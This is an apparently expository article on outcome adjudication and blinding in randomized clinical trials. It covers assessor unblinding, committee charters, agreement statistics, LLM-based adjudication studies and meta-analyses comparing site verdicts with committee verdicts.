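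Suppose surgery is useless, and assessors raise a patient's score by 0.2 standard deviations if they believe the patient had surgery and lower it by 0.2 if they believe the patient had tablets. In the first trial, the average rises by 0.08 in the surgery arm (60% of 0.2 minus 20% of 0.2) and falls by 0.08 in the tablet arm, so surgery appears to improve scores by 0.16 standard deviations. In the second trial, both averages rise by 0.08, so the difference between them is still zero. *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) reports the same biases in simulated trials where participants' beliefs distorted their outcomes. In those simulations, even the second pattern could leave a small bias when the treatment worked.

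Trialists often treat a blinding index above 0.2 or 0.3 as a sign of unblinding. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, warn against relying on such cut-offs. In one of their hypothetical examples, 15 people in each arm guess the treatment correctly, none guess wrongly and 85 say they don't know. The index is 0.15 in both arms, below both cut-offs, even though every guess was right. If these people were assessors, they might know the treatment of 15% of the patients, and changing the verdict on 3% can be enough to create a false effect.

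An assessor can also say "don't know" out of caution. In a Swiss study of back massage, *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, one of the three assessors answered "don't know" every time. Another had an index of 0.27 in the active arm and −0.23 in the control arm, which suggests a habit of guessing "active", although the confidence intervals were wide. Neither pattern was visible in the assessors' pooled indices for the two arms, 0.09 and −0.10.

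### When a guess is only a hunch

The main objection to these tests, which also applied in IMS III, is that assessors may guess the treatment from how the patient did. Suppose assessors have no other clues and guess "surgery" whenever a patient did well. If 70% of surgical patients and 30% of the others do well, the index will be 0.40 in both arms, as if blinding had failed, but only because surgery works. If surgery has no effect and 70% do well in both arms, the same guesses will give an index of 0.40 in the surgical arm and −0.40 in the other. The CONSORT guideline no longer recommends reporting these tests.

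One reply is to ask for the guess before anyone knows the outcome. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) tried this with patients rather than assessors in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*. Their two trials compared a sham procedure with scratching the lining of the womb, which was supposed to help couples conceive. They randomly assigned 278 women to guess their treatment either in the first two weeks or after three months, when the women knew whether they were pregnant.

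The index in the scratching arm was 0.60 for early guesses and 0.41 for late ones. In the sham arm it was 0.19 and 0.27. The delay made little difference overall, but late guessers who had conceived were more likely to believe they'd had the real procedure. In the scratching arm, all nine women who had conceived guessed this, compared with 29 of the 57 who had not. In the sham arm, 5 of the 8 who had conceived did, compared with 15 of the other 62. The trials found no evidence that scratching helped, so these women were probably inferring the treatment from the outcome. Only 17 of the 136 late guessers had conceived, and a more common outcome could have distorted the index much more.

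Lensen and colleagues also asked the women to explain their guesses. Of the 83 who correctly guessed scratching and gave a reason, 53 mentioned pain during the procedure and 14 had only a hunch. Pain was a real clue because the sham hurt much less, and a trialist could address this by designing a more convincing sham.

A committee member usually reads about the outcome and any clues to the treatment in the same dossier, so there may be no good time to ask for a guess at the treatment before the member knows the outcome. Asking for the reason behind the guess is more useful, particularly if the member has to point to the passage that revealed the treatment.

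O'Keeffe prefers to have assessors log each time they learn a patient's treatment. Of the 12 trials in her review that tracked or tested blinding, five kept such a log, four asked assessors to guess the treatment, and three did both. A log records disclosures rather than hunches, but it omits any that an assessor fails to notice or would rather not admit.

### When an assessor finds out

If an assessor learns the treatment during an interview, the scores already given can stand. A new rater can re-score that interview from a masked recording, if one exists, and a different assessor usually conducts later interviews. Dossiers are simpler to handle. Staff remove the clue, pass the case to another committee member and check whether other files from the same hospital contain the same clue.

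It is better to keep patients who reveal their treatment in the analysis, use their replacement scores where these exist, and report the number of disclosures in each arm. Excluding these patients could bias the comparison, because therapy patients have more to reveal and those it helped may be more eager to talk about it. Suppose 60 of 100 therapy patients and 50 of 100 control patients improve, and 20 therapy patients, 18 of whom improved, tell the assessor about their treatment. Excluding those 20 lowers the therapy arm's improvement rate from 60% to 52.5% and cuts its advantage over the control arm from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

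O'Keeffe found that the trials she reviewed had neglected adverse events. An assessor who learns during an interview that a patient is at risk may have to contact the clinical team, and can easily find out which treatment the patient received in the process. She recommends deciding in advance who will handle these cases. This is harder for a small team whose assessors also run the trial day to day.

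## How the committee reaches a verdict

Two neurologists can read the same masked dossier and disagree about whether the patient had a stroke. Trial organizers plan for this in the committee's charter, which sets out who the members are, what they judge and what rules they follow. The charter has to be written before the first case arrives, because members who write the rules after seeing cases may fit the rules to them.

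### What goes into a charter

*Use of endpoint adjudication to improve the quality and validity* (Seltzer, Heise and colleagues, 2017) describes what a charter should contain. Its recommendations came out of a 2016 meeting, co-sponsored by the FDA, on medical device trials, but they are not FDA rules.

A committee needs at least three voting members to break ties. Together, the members should know the disease, the procedure and how doctors practise in the countries taking part. They should not own shares in the sponsor or a competitor, advise either of them, or work at a hospital in the trial, as the assessors in IMS III did. Academic trial leaders can want a treatment to succeed as much as a company does. The committee in SNaPP, a trial of two drugs that reverse muscle relaxants after an operation, therefore makes its decisions independently of the trial's coordinating team and steering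 committee, according to the protocol, *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications*.

The committee, the sponsor and the investigators should agree on definitions before the trial starts, and the charter should justify any departure from established ones. It should also state the minimum evidence required for each kind of event, including whether members need the scan itself or only the written report.

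Members should start reading while the trial is still running, since hospitals find it harder to retrieve records after it ends. In ENOS, a trial of blood pressure treatment after a stroke, 9% of adverse events took at least 90 days to adjudicate because adjudicators needed more information (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018, *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results*).

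When records are missing, Seltzer and colleagues prefer members to reach a verdict from whatever evidence there is, using the same method each time, rather than follow the simplest rule and count an undocumented event as no event. The choice matters most in an open-label trial, where records may go missing more often in one arm. Suppose each arm has 100 true strokes, and essential records are missing for 25 of them in the surgical arm and 10 in the other. Under the simplest rule, the committee counts 75 strokes against 90, and surgery that has no effect on strokes appears to prevent a sixth of them. A statistician can check how much the result depends on the rule by repeating the analysis with the undocumented cases counted as events.

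### Checking the committee's own work

Seltzer and colleagues recommend an audit to check that the committee decides similar cases the same way throughout the trial. One method is to resend members a few old cases, with new case numbers and no warning, and see whether they reach the same verdicts.

A blinded committee still needs such checks, because one that gradually becomes stricter can favour one arm if the arms have their events at different times. Suppose each arm produces 60 possible strokes. Operations cause strokes early, so the committee reviews 40 of the surgical arm's cases in its first year and 20 in its second, while the tablet arm has 20 and then 40. If members confirm 80% of cases in the first year and 60% in the second, they count 44 strokes after surgery and 40 with tablets, although the evidence was equally convincing in both arms. In a real trial, patients join over several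 years, which mixes early and late events and makes the difference smaller.

Twenty resubmitted cases would probably reveal a change as large as this one, but not a shift of a few percentage points. Members may recognize an unusual case, so the best cases to resubmit are ordinary and doubtful.

### What regulators ask for

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. The FDA adopts and issues them as guidance to industry, according to its copy of an earlier draft, ICH's *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) E6(R3)* (2023). The latest final version, ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), was adopted in June.

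The ICH guideline, as published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), is much less detailed than the advice from the 2016 meeting. Under it, sponsors "may" set up an adjudication committee in certain trials. The committee should typically be blinded to treatment whether or not the trial is. It needs members with relevant expertise and "managed" conflicts of interest, written procedures such as a charter, and a record of its decisions. The sponsor must document its agreement with the committee before work begins. The section on committees does not specify how many people should read a case or how they should settle a disagreement.

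The guideline describes the committee's job as reviewing endpoints that investigators report, so a trial could follow that wording and have no triggers. In PURSUIT, reviewing only the reported endpoints would have missed more than half of the confirmed heart attacks.

Godolphin and colleagues quote other guidance from the two agencies that recommends adjudication when the treatment is not blinded or when the endpoint is complex or partly subjective. Both agencies also want a committee to judge cardiovascular outcomes in the later trials of diabetes drugs, the field of the rosiglitazone dispute.

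The FDA has also asked what happens to the cases a committee rejects. Committees reject about a quarter of the events that sites report, according to *Methods for safety and endpoint ascertainment* (Fanaroff, Haque and colleagues, 2020). Sometimes the patient had a milder form of the same problem, and sometimes the documents are inadequate. In other cases the patient had a different illness, such as pneumonia reported as heart failure, which could be an unrecorded side effect of the treatment. The Duke institute that readjudicated RECORD had its committee members flag such cases in two trials with 24,215 patients. Among 2982 rejected cases, staff found 22 serious adverse events that the sites had not reported. Fanaroff and colleagues do not recommend doing this extra check routinely.

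### MR CLEAN, case by case

MR CLEAN was a Dutch open-label trial of removing the clot from a blocked brain artery after a stroke. As in PRECIOUS, the main outcome was the patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale after 90 days. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) traced how each patient's score came about.

One research nurse telephoned all 500 patients, or a relative or carer, and followed a standard script. Nobody had told her the patients' treatments, but a patient could reveal theirs during the call, so she did not count as blinded in the trial. She scored each patient and wrote down how the patients described their daily lives. Two neurologists from a blinded committee of five then independently scored a masked report of each interview. If they disagreed, a third neurologist decided.

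| What the two neurologists did | Patients | Final score differed from the nurse's |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreed with the nurse | 402 | 0 |
| Agreed with each other but not with the nurse | 23 | 23 |
| Disagreed with each other, so a third decided | 75 | 30 |
| Total | 500 | 53 |

No score changed by more than one point. One correction needed no clinical judgement. The committee changed a patient's score from 6 (dead) to 5 because the patient was alive on day 90 and died on day 91.

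The nurse gave a worse score than the committee to 18 of the 233 patients in the clot removal arm and 18 of the 267 in the usual care arm. She gave a better score to 6 and 11 patients, respectively. On average, her scores were too high by 0.05 points after clot removal and 0.03 points with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59 for the pattern of errors).

The trial's result was a common odds ratio, which compares the odds of a better score between the arms and assumes that the ratio is the same wherever the scale is divided. It was 1.60 (1.16 to 2.21) on the nurse's scores and 1.67 (1.21 to 2.30) on the committee's, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.96. A higher odds ratio means clot removal did better, so the treatment looked very slightly worse on the nurse's scores. Enthusiasm for a new treatment would have had the opposite effect.

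van der Ende and colleagues conclude that a committee adds little when a single trained interviewer, whom nobody has told the treatment, follows a script from a central office. They contrast this with REVASCAT, where staff at the hospitals did the scoring and 32% of scores were misclassified, against 11% in MR CLEAN.

This conclusion is reasonable about scoring, but the committee was less independent of the nurse than it appears from the figures. The third neurologist saw her score along with those of the first two, and chose hers in 45 of the 75 disputed cases. Often, one of the first two neurologists had probably agreed with her. The third would then have seen two matching scores against one, and one of the matching scores was from the nurse, who might have learned the treatment. If the third neurologist had not seen the earlier scores, the committee might have changed anywhere from 23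 to 98 scores.

The masked report in MR CLEAN contained only what the nurse had written. If a patient mentioned the procedure and she then asked less searching questions about his difficulties, the neurologists would have scored an account that was too favourable. Comparing two scores of the same account can't reveal this, and MR CLEAN did not test whether the nurse could tell which treatment patients had received. PRECIOUS avoided part of the problem by letting its adjudicators watch the interviews, although they still depended on the questions the interviewer had asked.

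### Settling disagreements

Adding a third reader is the way to settle a disagreement that takes the least work. If there are only two possible verdicts and the third reader does not know the earlier votes, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, but only the disputed cases need a third reading. MR CLEAN needed 1075 readings this way instead of 1500. On a longer scale, the third reader may give a third score, so the charter has to specify which score to use, as PRECIOUS did by using the median.

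A third reader who sees the earlier votes acts as an arbitrator. Seeing the votes can help the arbitrator notice that one reader overlooked a scan, but it also gives the earlier readers influence over the result, especially if the arbitrator knows which vote came from a famous professor. Staff can pass on the readers' reasons without their names and leave out the verdict of anyone who was not blinded.

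Committee members can discuss a case until they agree. Discussion corrects simple mistakes quickly, but a senior or stubborn member may win arguments for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Discussion can also unblind the whole group if one member mentions a clue to the treatment.

In ENOS, a single adjudicator reviewed each event and discussed any doubts with the chief investigator. The chief investigator was blinded to the treatment, but the person leading a trial is hardly independent of it, and an adjudicator may find it difficult to overrule him.

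The third option is to take disputed cases to the full committee, which brings in more kinds of expertise. It is also the most expensive, and whoever speaks first can sway more people. Seltzer and colleagues advise members to seek consensus and, if that fails, take a majority vote.

Voting separately before any discussion is safer in an open-label trial. Suppose one of three members has worked out which treatment each patient received and always votes for the outcome she expects. If the members vote separately and the other two agree on 85% of cases, her vote can decide only the remaining 15%. In a discussion, she may also change the verdict on cases where the other two would have agreed.

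The minutes should record those first votes and the reasons for them, as Seltzer and colleagues recommend. A statistician can then calculate the treatment effect twice, once from the first votes and once from the final verdicts. If the discussions moved verdicts mostly in one arm's favour, the two results will differ.

### Cohen's kappa

Two readers who each classify few cases as events will agree on most cases even if they guess. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. In this invented example, two committee members each read the same 200 cases.

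| | Second reader: event | Second reader: no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: event | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First reader: no event | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

The two readers agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. Each records an event in 37.5% of cases. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would record an event in 14.1% of cases (0.375 × 0.375) and both would record no event in 39.1% (0.625 × 0.625), so they would agree on 53.1% by chance.

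kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.531) ÷ (1 − 0.531) = 0.68

The readers' kappa was 0.68, meaning they achieved 68% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A kappa of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Kappa depends on how common the event is. Suppose the readers again disagree on 15 cases each way, but agree on only 5 events and on 165 non-events. They still agree on 85% of cases, but chance alone would now produce 82%, so kappa falls to 0.17. Kappas from two trials are therefore difficult to compare unless events were about equally common in both. Like the simple rate of agreement, kappa does not show whether the disagreements favour one arm.

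When verdicts lie on a scale, a weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement. Two neurologists who score a patient 2 and 3 count as agreeing more closely than if they had given scores of 1 and 5.

### Judging the cause of an event in ENOS

ENOS randomly assigned 4011 patients to a skin patch that lowers blood pressure or to no patch. Some of them were also randomly assigned to stop or continue their usual blood pressure tablets. Site investigators, who knew the treatments, reported 1473 serious adverse events. For each event, they gave a diagnosis and rated how likely the treatment was to have caused it, on a five-step scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". A blinded adjudicator then confirmed or changed these judgements.

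| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88% | 0.85 |
| Cause, five steps | 56% | 0.31 (weighted) |
| Cause, "probably" or "definitely" against the rest | 99% | 0.54 |

The adjudicators and investigators agreed on the cause of only 808 of 1452 events, even though the adjudicators could see the investigators' opinions, which should have raised agreement. Most of the disagreement was minor. In 479 of the 644 disputed events, one side answered "definitely not" and the other "unlikely".

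The 99% in the last row is just as misleading, but it overstates agreement. Both sides rarely attributed an event to the treatment, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. Of the 32 events that at least one side thought the treatment had probably or definitely caused, the two sides agreed on only 12.

Blinding may be partly responsible for the poor agreement. An investigator who knew that a patient had no patch could rule the patch out, whereas a blinded adjudicator had to ask whether a patch could have caused the event if the patient had worn one. Seltzer and colleagues warn that blinding can make it harder to judge causes. A trial can have the blinded committee decide what happened and let people who know the treatment judge the cause, or it can compare how often each event occurred in each arm.

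Adjudication changed the results for particular diagnoses but not the overall safety result. The investigators counted 522 patients with a serious event in the patch arm and 509 in the other arm, while the adjudicators counted 520 and 502.

| Patients affected, patch against no patch | Investigators | Adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent stroke | 57 against 32 (P = 0.007) | 47 against 35 (P = 0.17) |
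| Extension of the first stroke | 50 against 37 (P = 0.15) | 59 against 37 (P = 0.021) |

Adjudication changed a significant excess of new strokes into a significant excess of old strokes getting worse. The combined totals for the two rows barely changed, from 107 against 69 to 106 against 72 (if no patient had both), so the adjudicators seem mainly to have moved patients from one label to the other. Godolphin and colleagues caution that the numbers are small and that they ran many tests.

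### Software as an adjudicator

Having a committee apply a definition to every participant's records is too expensive, but software could do it. Researchers have recently tested software in several kinds of adjudication. *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program developed on one large trial and adapted to a second, EUCLID, using 20 suspected events of each kind. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's language model o1-mini adjudicated events in a heart attack trial, PARADISE-MI, and a second model estimated how certain each verdict was. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 applied a committee's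 guidelines to deaths in a trial by the drug company Eli Lilly.

Two other studies trained models to read the kind of material that MR CLEAN relied on. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, trained a small model to read transcripts of calls to patients in a Chinese trial of two ways of scanning the heart. Silva, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Modified Rankin Scale in Electronic Health Records*, trained one to give a Rankin score from short excerpts of hospital notes, though not in a trial.

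| Study | Human standard | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vemulapalli and colleagues | Human adjudication in EUCLID | 86.4% of endpoints, 99.4% of non-endpoints |
| Marti-Castellote and colleagues | The trial's committee | 86% of deaths, 76% of possible heart attacks, 84% of possible strokes |
| Sivarajkumar and colleagues | Expert adjudication | 68% of deaths (cardiovascular or not) |
| Shi and colleagues | Two people who heard the call, then a panel if they disagreed | 93.7% of answers |
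| Silva and colleagues | Two raters, then discussion, then a third rater | 77% of scores |

GPT-4 and o1-mini are old models, and newer ones may do better. The percentages are also not comparable with one another. Silva and colleagues, for example, left out patients on whom their raters could not agree. Their weighted kappa was high, at 0.92, because most errors were of one point, but the model correctly identified only about a quarter of patients with a score of 2. This is a serious weakness because trials often count patients with a score of 2 as independent and those with a score of 3 as dependent.

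Automated adjudication works better when people review the difficult cases. In PARADISE-MI, the system was confident about 46% of possible heart attacks and agreed with the committee on 89% of those. Its agreement on the rest works out at about 65%. In EUCLID, having people review the 30% of cases the program was least certain about raised the share of endpoints correctly classified from 86.4% to 95.6%. Part of that gain was automatic, because human verdicts were the reference standard and every case given to a person therefore counted as correct.

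The treatment effects differed little between software and human adjudication. In PARADISE-MI, the hazard ratio was 0.91 with the software and 0.90 with the committee. In EUCLID, it was 0.98 with the program alone, 1.04 with human help and 1.02 with people alone. But random misclassification usually moves a hazard ratio towards 1, and EUCLID's was already close to 1, so the trial could not show whether using the software would hide a real benefit.

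For an open-label trial, the important question is whether the software makes more errors in one arm. The abstracts of the EUCLID and PARADISE-MI studies give no error rates by arm, but Shi and colleagues report that their model disagreed with the human standard on 6.6% of answers in one arm and 6.1% in the other (P = 0.44). On one of the five questions, whether the patient was taking medication, agreement was associated with the arm (adjusted odds ratio 2.8, P = 0.004). This may be chance, since the researchers tested many characteristics, but it is a reason for trialists to check each question separately.

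Withholding the assignment from a model does not blind it if the text contains clues. Shi and colleagues removed patients' names from the calls but do not describe masking the treatment. EUCLID and PARADISE-MI were double-blind drug trials, so their records would have contained few clues. None of these studies shows how software would handle records from an open-label surgical trial.

Trialists could test whether signs of treatment influence adjudication software by running the same dossier twice, once as written and once with those signs changed to suggest the other arm. If the verdict changes by more than the usual variation between repeated runs, the software is responding to those signs. The test is harder to use on a committee member, who would probably notice the second copy.

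Software also depends on the people who collect the evidence. Shi and colleagues compared their model's answers about surgery, based on calls with patients, with the committee's verdicts on whether the patients had had an invasive heart scan. The model agreed with the committee in only 53% of cases, and people who had listened to the same calls agreed in 56%. The committee had the patients' medical records. In the calls, interviewers had asked about "surgery" because patients might not recognize the name of the scan, and the subject never came up in 31% of them.

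Software's judgments can drift over time, as a committee's can. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same calls from one hospital on three occasions. It agreed with the human standard on 87.5% of answers in September 2023, 83.4% in January 2024 and 87.3% in April 2025. A charter that allows software should therefore name the exact version, and staff should rerun a set of old cases before each new batch.

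## When a blinded committee changes the result of a trial

A trial with a committee often has two verdicts on each case, one from the site investigator and one from the committee, so statisticians can calculate the treatment effect from either set. In most trials that have made both available, the two estimates are almost identical, so some trialists think most committees waste money.

### The case against routine committees

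*Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), a Cochrane review, covers 47 randomized trials with 275,078 patients. In each trial, site assessors and a committee judged the same yes-or-no outcome, which left some room for judgement. The reviewers divided the sites' odds ratio by the committee's to get a ratio of odds ratios (ROR). An ROR below 1 means that the experimental treatment looked better in the sites' assessments than in the committee's. The pooled ROR was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04), and the RORs varied between trials no more than chance would explain.

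Two narrower reviews had similar results. *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes in large simple RCTs* (Pogue, Walter and Yusuf, 2009) compared reported with adjudicated events in ten trials with 95,038 participants and found a ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02). *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of 14 trials whose main outcome was stroke or a composite that included it. The treatment effect based on the sites' assessments, divided by the effect based on the committee's, was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10). The 2022 review found no stroke trial whose conclusions would have changed without a committee.

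The hazard ratios from three large stroke trials are typical. A value below 1 favours the treatment under test.

| Trial | Treatment tested | Site investigators | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESS | Blood pressure tablets | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.85) | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) |
| SOCRATES | Ticagrelor instead of aspirin | 0.88 (0.78 to 1.00) | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) |
| POINT | Clopidogrel added to aspirin | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |

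The committees in these trials changed some of the investigators' verdicts. In POINT, investigators and adjudicators agreed on 90.7% of the main events (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*). Adjudication reduced the number of patients with an event from 129 to 121 in the clopidogrel arm and from 170 to 160 in the placebo arm. Both arms lost about 6% of their events, as one would expect in a double-blind trial, so the hazard ratio hardly changed.

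### Why an average of 1.00 can hide observer bias

In 35 of the 47 trials in the Cochrane review, the site assessors did not know the treatment either. The reviewers separated these trials from the open ones, which they divided by how the committee got its cases.

| Site assessors | How the committee got its cases | Trials | ROR, site divided by committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any method | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
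| Knew the treatment | Site assessors picked them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Knew the treatment | Independently of the site assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

The widths of the intervals suggest that the 35 blinded trials carry about 92% of the weight in the pooled result. Even if all 12 open trials had produced an ROR of 0.76, the overall average would still have been about 0.98. The pooled ROR of 1.00 is therefore almost no evidence about open trials, although it is good evidence about blinded ones.

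The ROR of 0.76 is close to the 0.71 found in trials where a blinded and an unblinded assessor both judged the same patients. But it comes from only two trials, and its interval includes both a halving of the odds ratio and no bias. The strength of the evidence that the three groups differ is also unclear. The review's abstract gives P = 0.03, but Godolphin and colleagues give P = 0.07, citing the same review. A standard test for subgroup differences, applied to the rounded figures in the table, gives about 0.16. The reviewers may have used another method, but the difference between the groups is best treated as tentative.

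In the ten trials where unblinded sites picked the cases, treatments looked no better in the sites' assessments than in the committees'. The investigators may have been unbiased, or the committees may have inherited their bias. In the earlier example of unequal reporting, 100 true events occurred in each arm of 1000 patients, but a useless treatment seemed to work because investigators reported 80 of them in the treated arm and 95 in the control arm. Suppose the investigators also report ten false events in each arm, and the committee rejects all of them.

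| Who counted | Events, treated arm | Events, control arm | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who found every true event | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Site investigators | 90 | 105 | 0.84 |
| Committee | 80 | 95 | 0.83 |

Both odds ratios are badly wrong, but their ratio (the ROR) is 1.02, so the two methods appear sound and in agreement. Comparing a committee with the investigators who supply its cases can reveal bias in how cases are judged, but not in which cases are sent to the committee.

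Investigators' opinions can also influence the committee. Of 15 stroke trials with verdicts from both the site and the committee, only six reported that the adjudicators did not know the site's verdict. An adjudicator who reads "probable stroke" at the top of a file may go along with it in a doubtful case, much as the third neurologist in MR CLEAN often sided with the nurse. This makes the two verdicts agree more often, whether or not the site was right.

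A committee may also improve site verdicts before it reviews any cases, because investigators who expect a check on their work may take more care. Godolphin and colleagues call this a "policing effect". The comparisons cannot measure it because every trial in them had a committee. If trialists stopped using committees because of these results, site verdicts might get worse.

Finally, many trials never released both sets of verdicts. The Cochrane reviewers had to leave out 11 trials with incomplete data, and 74 stroke trials that might have qualified for Godolphin's pooled analysis did not supply enough information. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that only about half of the reports claiming both local and central assessment gave both results. In those that did, local investigators tended to slightly overestimate the effect on tumour progression compared with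 central reviewers, but there was no sign of this for the share of patients whose tumours responded. The difference in progression is hard to interpret because central review has its own bias when scans stop early.

### How many wrong verdicts change a result

Few open trials have usable data, so in *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020) added errors to the committee's verdicts from five real stroke trials, one of which they split into three groups of patients. They changed verdicts at random but always in the new treatment's favour, removing events from the treated arm and adding events to the control arm. They increased the number of errors in small steps, ran each step 1000 times, and stopped when the interval for the ratio of the treatment effects with and without the added errors no longer included 1.

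In the trials with a yes-or-no outcome, they had to misclassify between 2.1% and 6% of participants. The percentage was smaller in larger trials. In the two trials that measured the outcome on a scale, the figures were 1.9% in TARDIS, with 3096 participants, and 27.8% in REVASCAT, with 206. Despite the bias, simple agreement between the altered and original verdicts stayed high in all but one trial.

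This test was demanding because it required the two effects to differ by more than chance. A much smaller difference can change a trial's conclusion if the result is close to the significance threshold, as in CREST-2's stenting trial.

Random errors have to be far more common than biased ones to have the same effect. Godolphin and colleagues simulated blinded trials in which investigators missed the same proportion of events in each arm. In a trial of 5000 people with 1000 events and a risk ratio of 0.82, the benefit stayed statistically significant until investigators had missed 649 events, equal to 13% of all participants. This is at least twice the share needed in the biased trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

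The figure of 649 accounts only for missed events. Real investigators also record events that did not happen, and these push the risk ratio towards 1. Suppose the investigators, like the careless readers in the first section, miss a quarter of the true events and wrongly record an event in one in eight people who had none. The risk ratio in the same trial would then be about 0.90 and only just significant (P about 0.04). A committee might well be worth having in a blinded trial with errors like these, but in POINT, PROGRESS and SOCRATES, investigators and adjudicators agreed on roughly nine events in ten.

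### REVASCAT

In REVASCAT, the open trial of clot removal after a stroke, hospital staff scored patients' disability in interviews, and central adjudicators then scored recordings of those interviews. Godolphin and colleagues report that the two scores matched for 63% of patients when the adjudicators had a telephone recording and 87% when they had video.

The common odds ratio for a worse score was 0.50 (0.30 to 0.83) with the local scores and 0.57 (0.35 to 0.95) with the central scores. Clot removal therefore looked slightly better with the local scores (ratio of odds ratios about 0.87). The trial would have been positive with either set of scores, and Godolphin and colleagues describe the effect as consistent.

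The interval for that ratio was 0.43 to 1.79. It is as wide as if the local and central scores came from different patients, so it probably exaggerates the uncertainty. Even so, REVASCAT was too small to be reassuring, because in the simulations more than a quarter of its patients had to be given a wrong score before the bias could be distinguished from chance. A ratio of 0.87 could be due to chance, or to a moderate observer bias that didn't change the trial's conclusion because clot removal works so well. In a trial of a treatment with no effect, the same bias would produce an odds ratio of 0.87, about the size of the effect in SOCRATES.

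### How a strict committee affected PARAGON-HF

A committee can also change a result by rejecting too many events. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, examined seven double-blind trials with 46,691 patients. Novartis sponsored all seven, and Wandel and several of the other researchers work for the company.

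The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the deaths that investigators had attributed to cardiovascular disease, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. These admissions are hard to classify because breathlessness has many causes and a patient may have several illnesses at once.

PARAGON-HF compared the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4822 patients. Its committee confirmed 69% of the reported admissions. In nearly 92% of the cases it rejected, the hospital had not sent enough documentation to meet the definition. The result based on the committee's verdicts was borderline and did not support a claim of benefit, whereas the result based on the investigators' reports was nominally significant. The result was also significant when experts judged the cases again under less strict criteria.

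Rejecting events can make a statistically significant benefit nonsignificant even if the committee treats both arms alike. Suppose the estimated relative benefit is 2.2 standard errors from no effect (P = 0.03), and the committee discards 31% of the events in each arm. The estimate stays the same, but with fewer events its standard error grows by a fifth. The benefit is then 1.8 standard errors from no effect (P = 0.07).

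A strict committee is meant to remove events that the drug could not have prevented, such as an admission for pneumonia. Removing them should make the estimated effect larger, though less precise. In these seven trials, the loss of precision was easier to see than the larger effect. When Wandel and colleagues used the investigators' reports instead of the committees' verdicts, the variance of the estimated effect on heart failure admissions (the square of its standard error) was typically 24% lower. For cardiovascular deaths it was 11% higher, so the committees' verdicts gave a more precise estimate for that outcome.

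Later death rates suggest that many of the rejected admissions were serious. In PARAGON-HF, 27.9% of patients with a confirmed first admission later died, compared with 26.5% of those with a rejected one and 10.7% of those with none. This doesn't prove the committee was wrong, since any hospital stay is a bad sign in a patient with heart failure. But a committee that rejects cases mainly because documents are missing is not really disagreeing with the investigator about the patient's condition.

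PARAGON-HF does not show that investigators' reports are the better count in general. Anyone who can choose between two counts after a trial can choose the one that gives a significant result. Before the trial, trialists can set a definition that hospitals are able to document.

### Comparing PROBE trials with double-blind trials

The comparisons so far compare two verdicts from the same trial. They cannot detect performance bias, because both verdicts concern the same patients, who received the same care, so the bias affects both equally. Comparing a PROBE trial with a double-blind trial of the same treatment can detect it.

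| Comparison | Biased verdicts | Biased case finding | Performance bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites against a committee that reads only their cases | Yes | No | No |
| Sites against a committee with independently found cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| PROBE trial against double-blind trial, both with blinded committees | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last comparison bears on the claim by Hansson, Hedner and Dahlöf that PROBE and double-blind trials are equivalent, because any difference not due to chance or the patients must come from something a committee cannot correct.

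The choice of outcome limits what a comparison of PROBE and double-blind trials can show. Blood pressure is a common choice, but an automatic monitor records it in every patient who wears one, and nobody has to judge the reading. If the two kinds of trial agree on such readings, that is reassuring about performance bias, but it isn't evidence about how a committee decides whether a dizzy spell was a stroke.

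Trials of anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, do have outcomes that need judgement. RE-LY compared dabigatran with openly given warfarin. Double-blind trials have tested other new anticoagulants against warfarin, but comparing them with RE-LY doesn't isolate the effect of blinding, because the drugs differ too. Patients on warfarin also need regular blood tests, so in an open trial they may see a doctor more often than patients on the new drug. A doctor who sees a patient more often can prevent some strokes (performance bias) and hear about others that would have gone unreported (biased case finding). The number of strokes alone isn't enough to separate these two effects.

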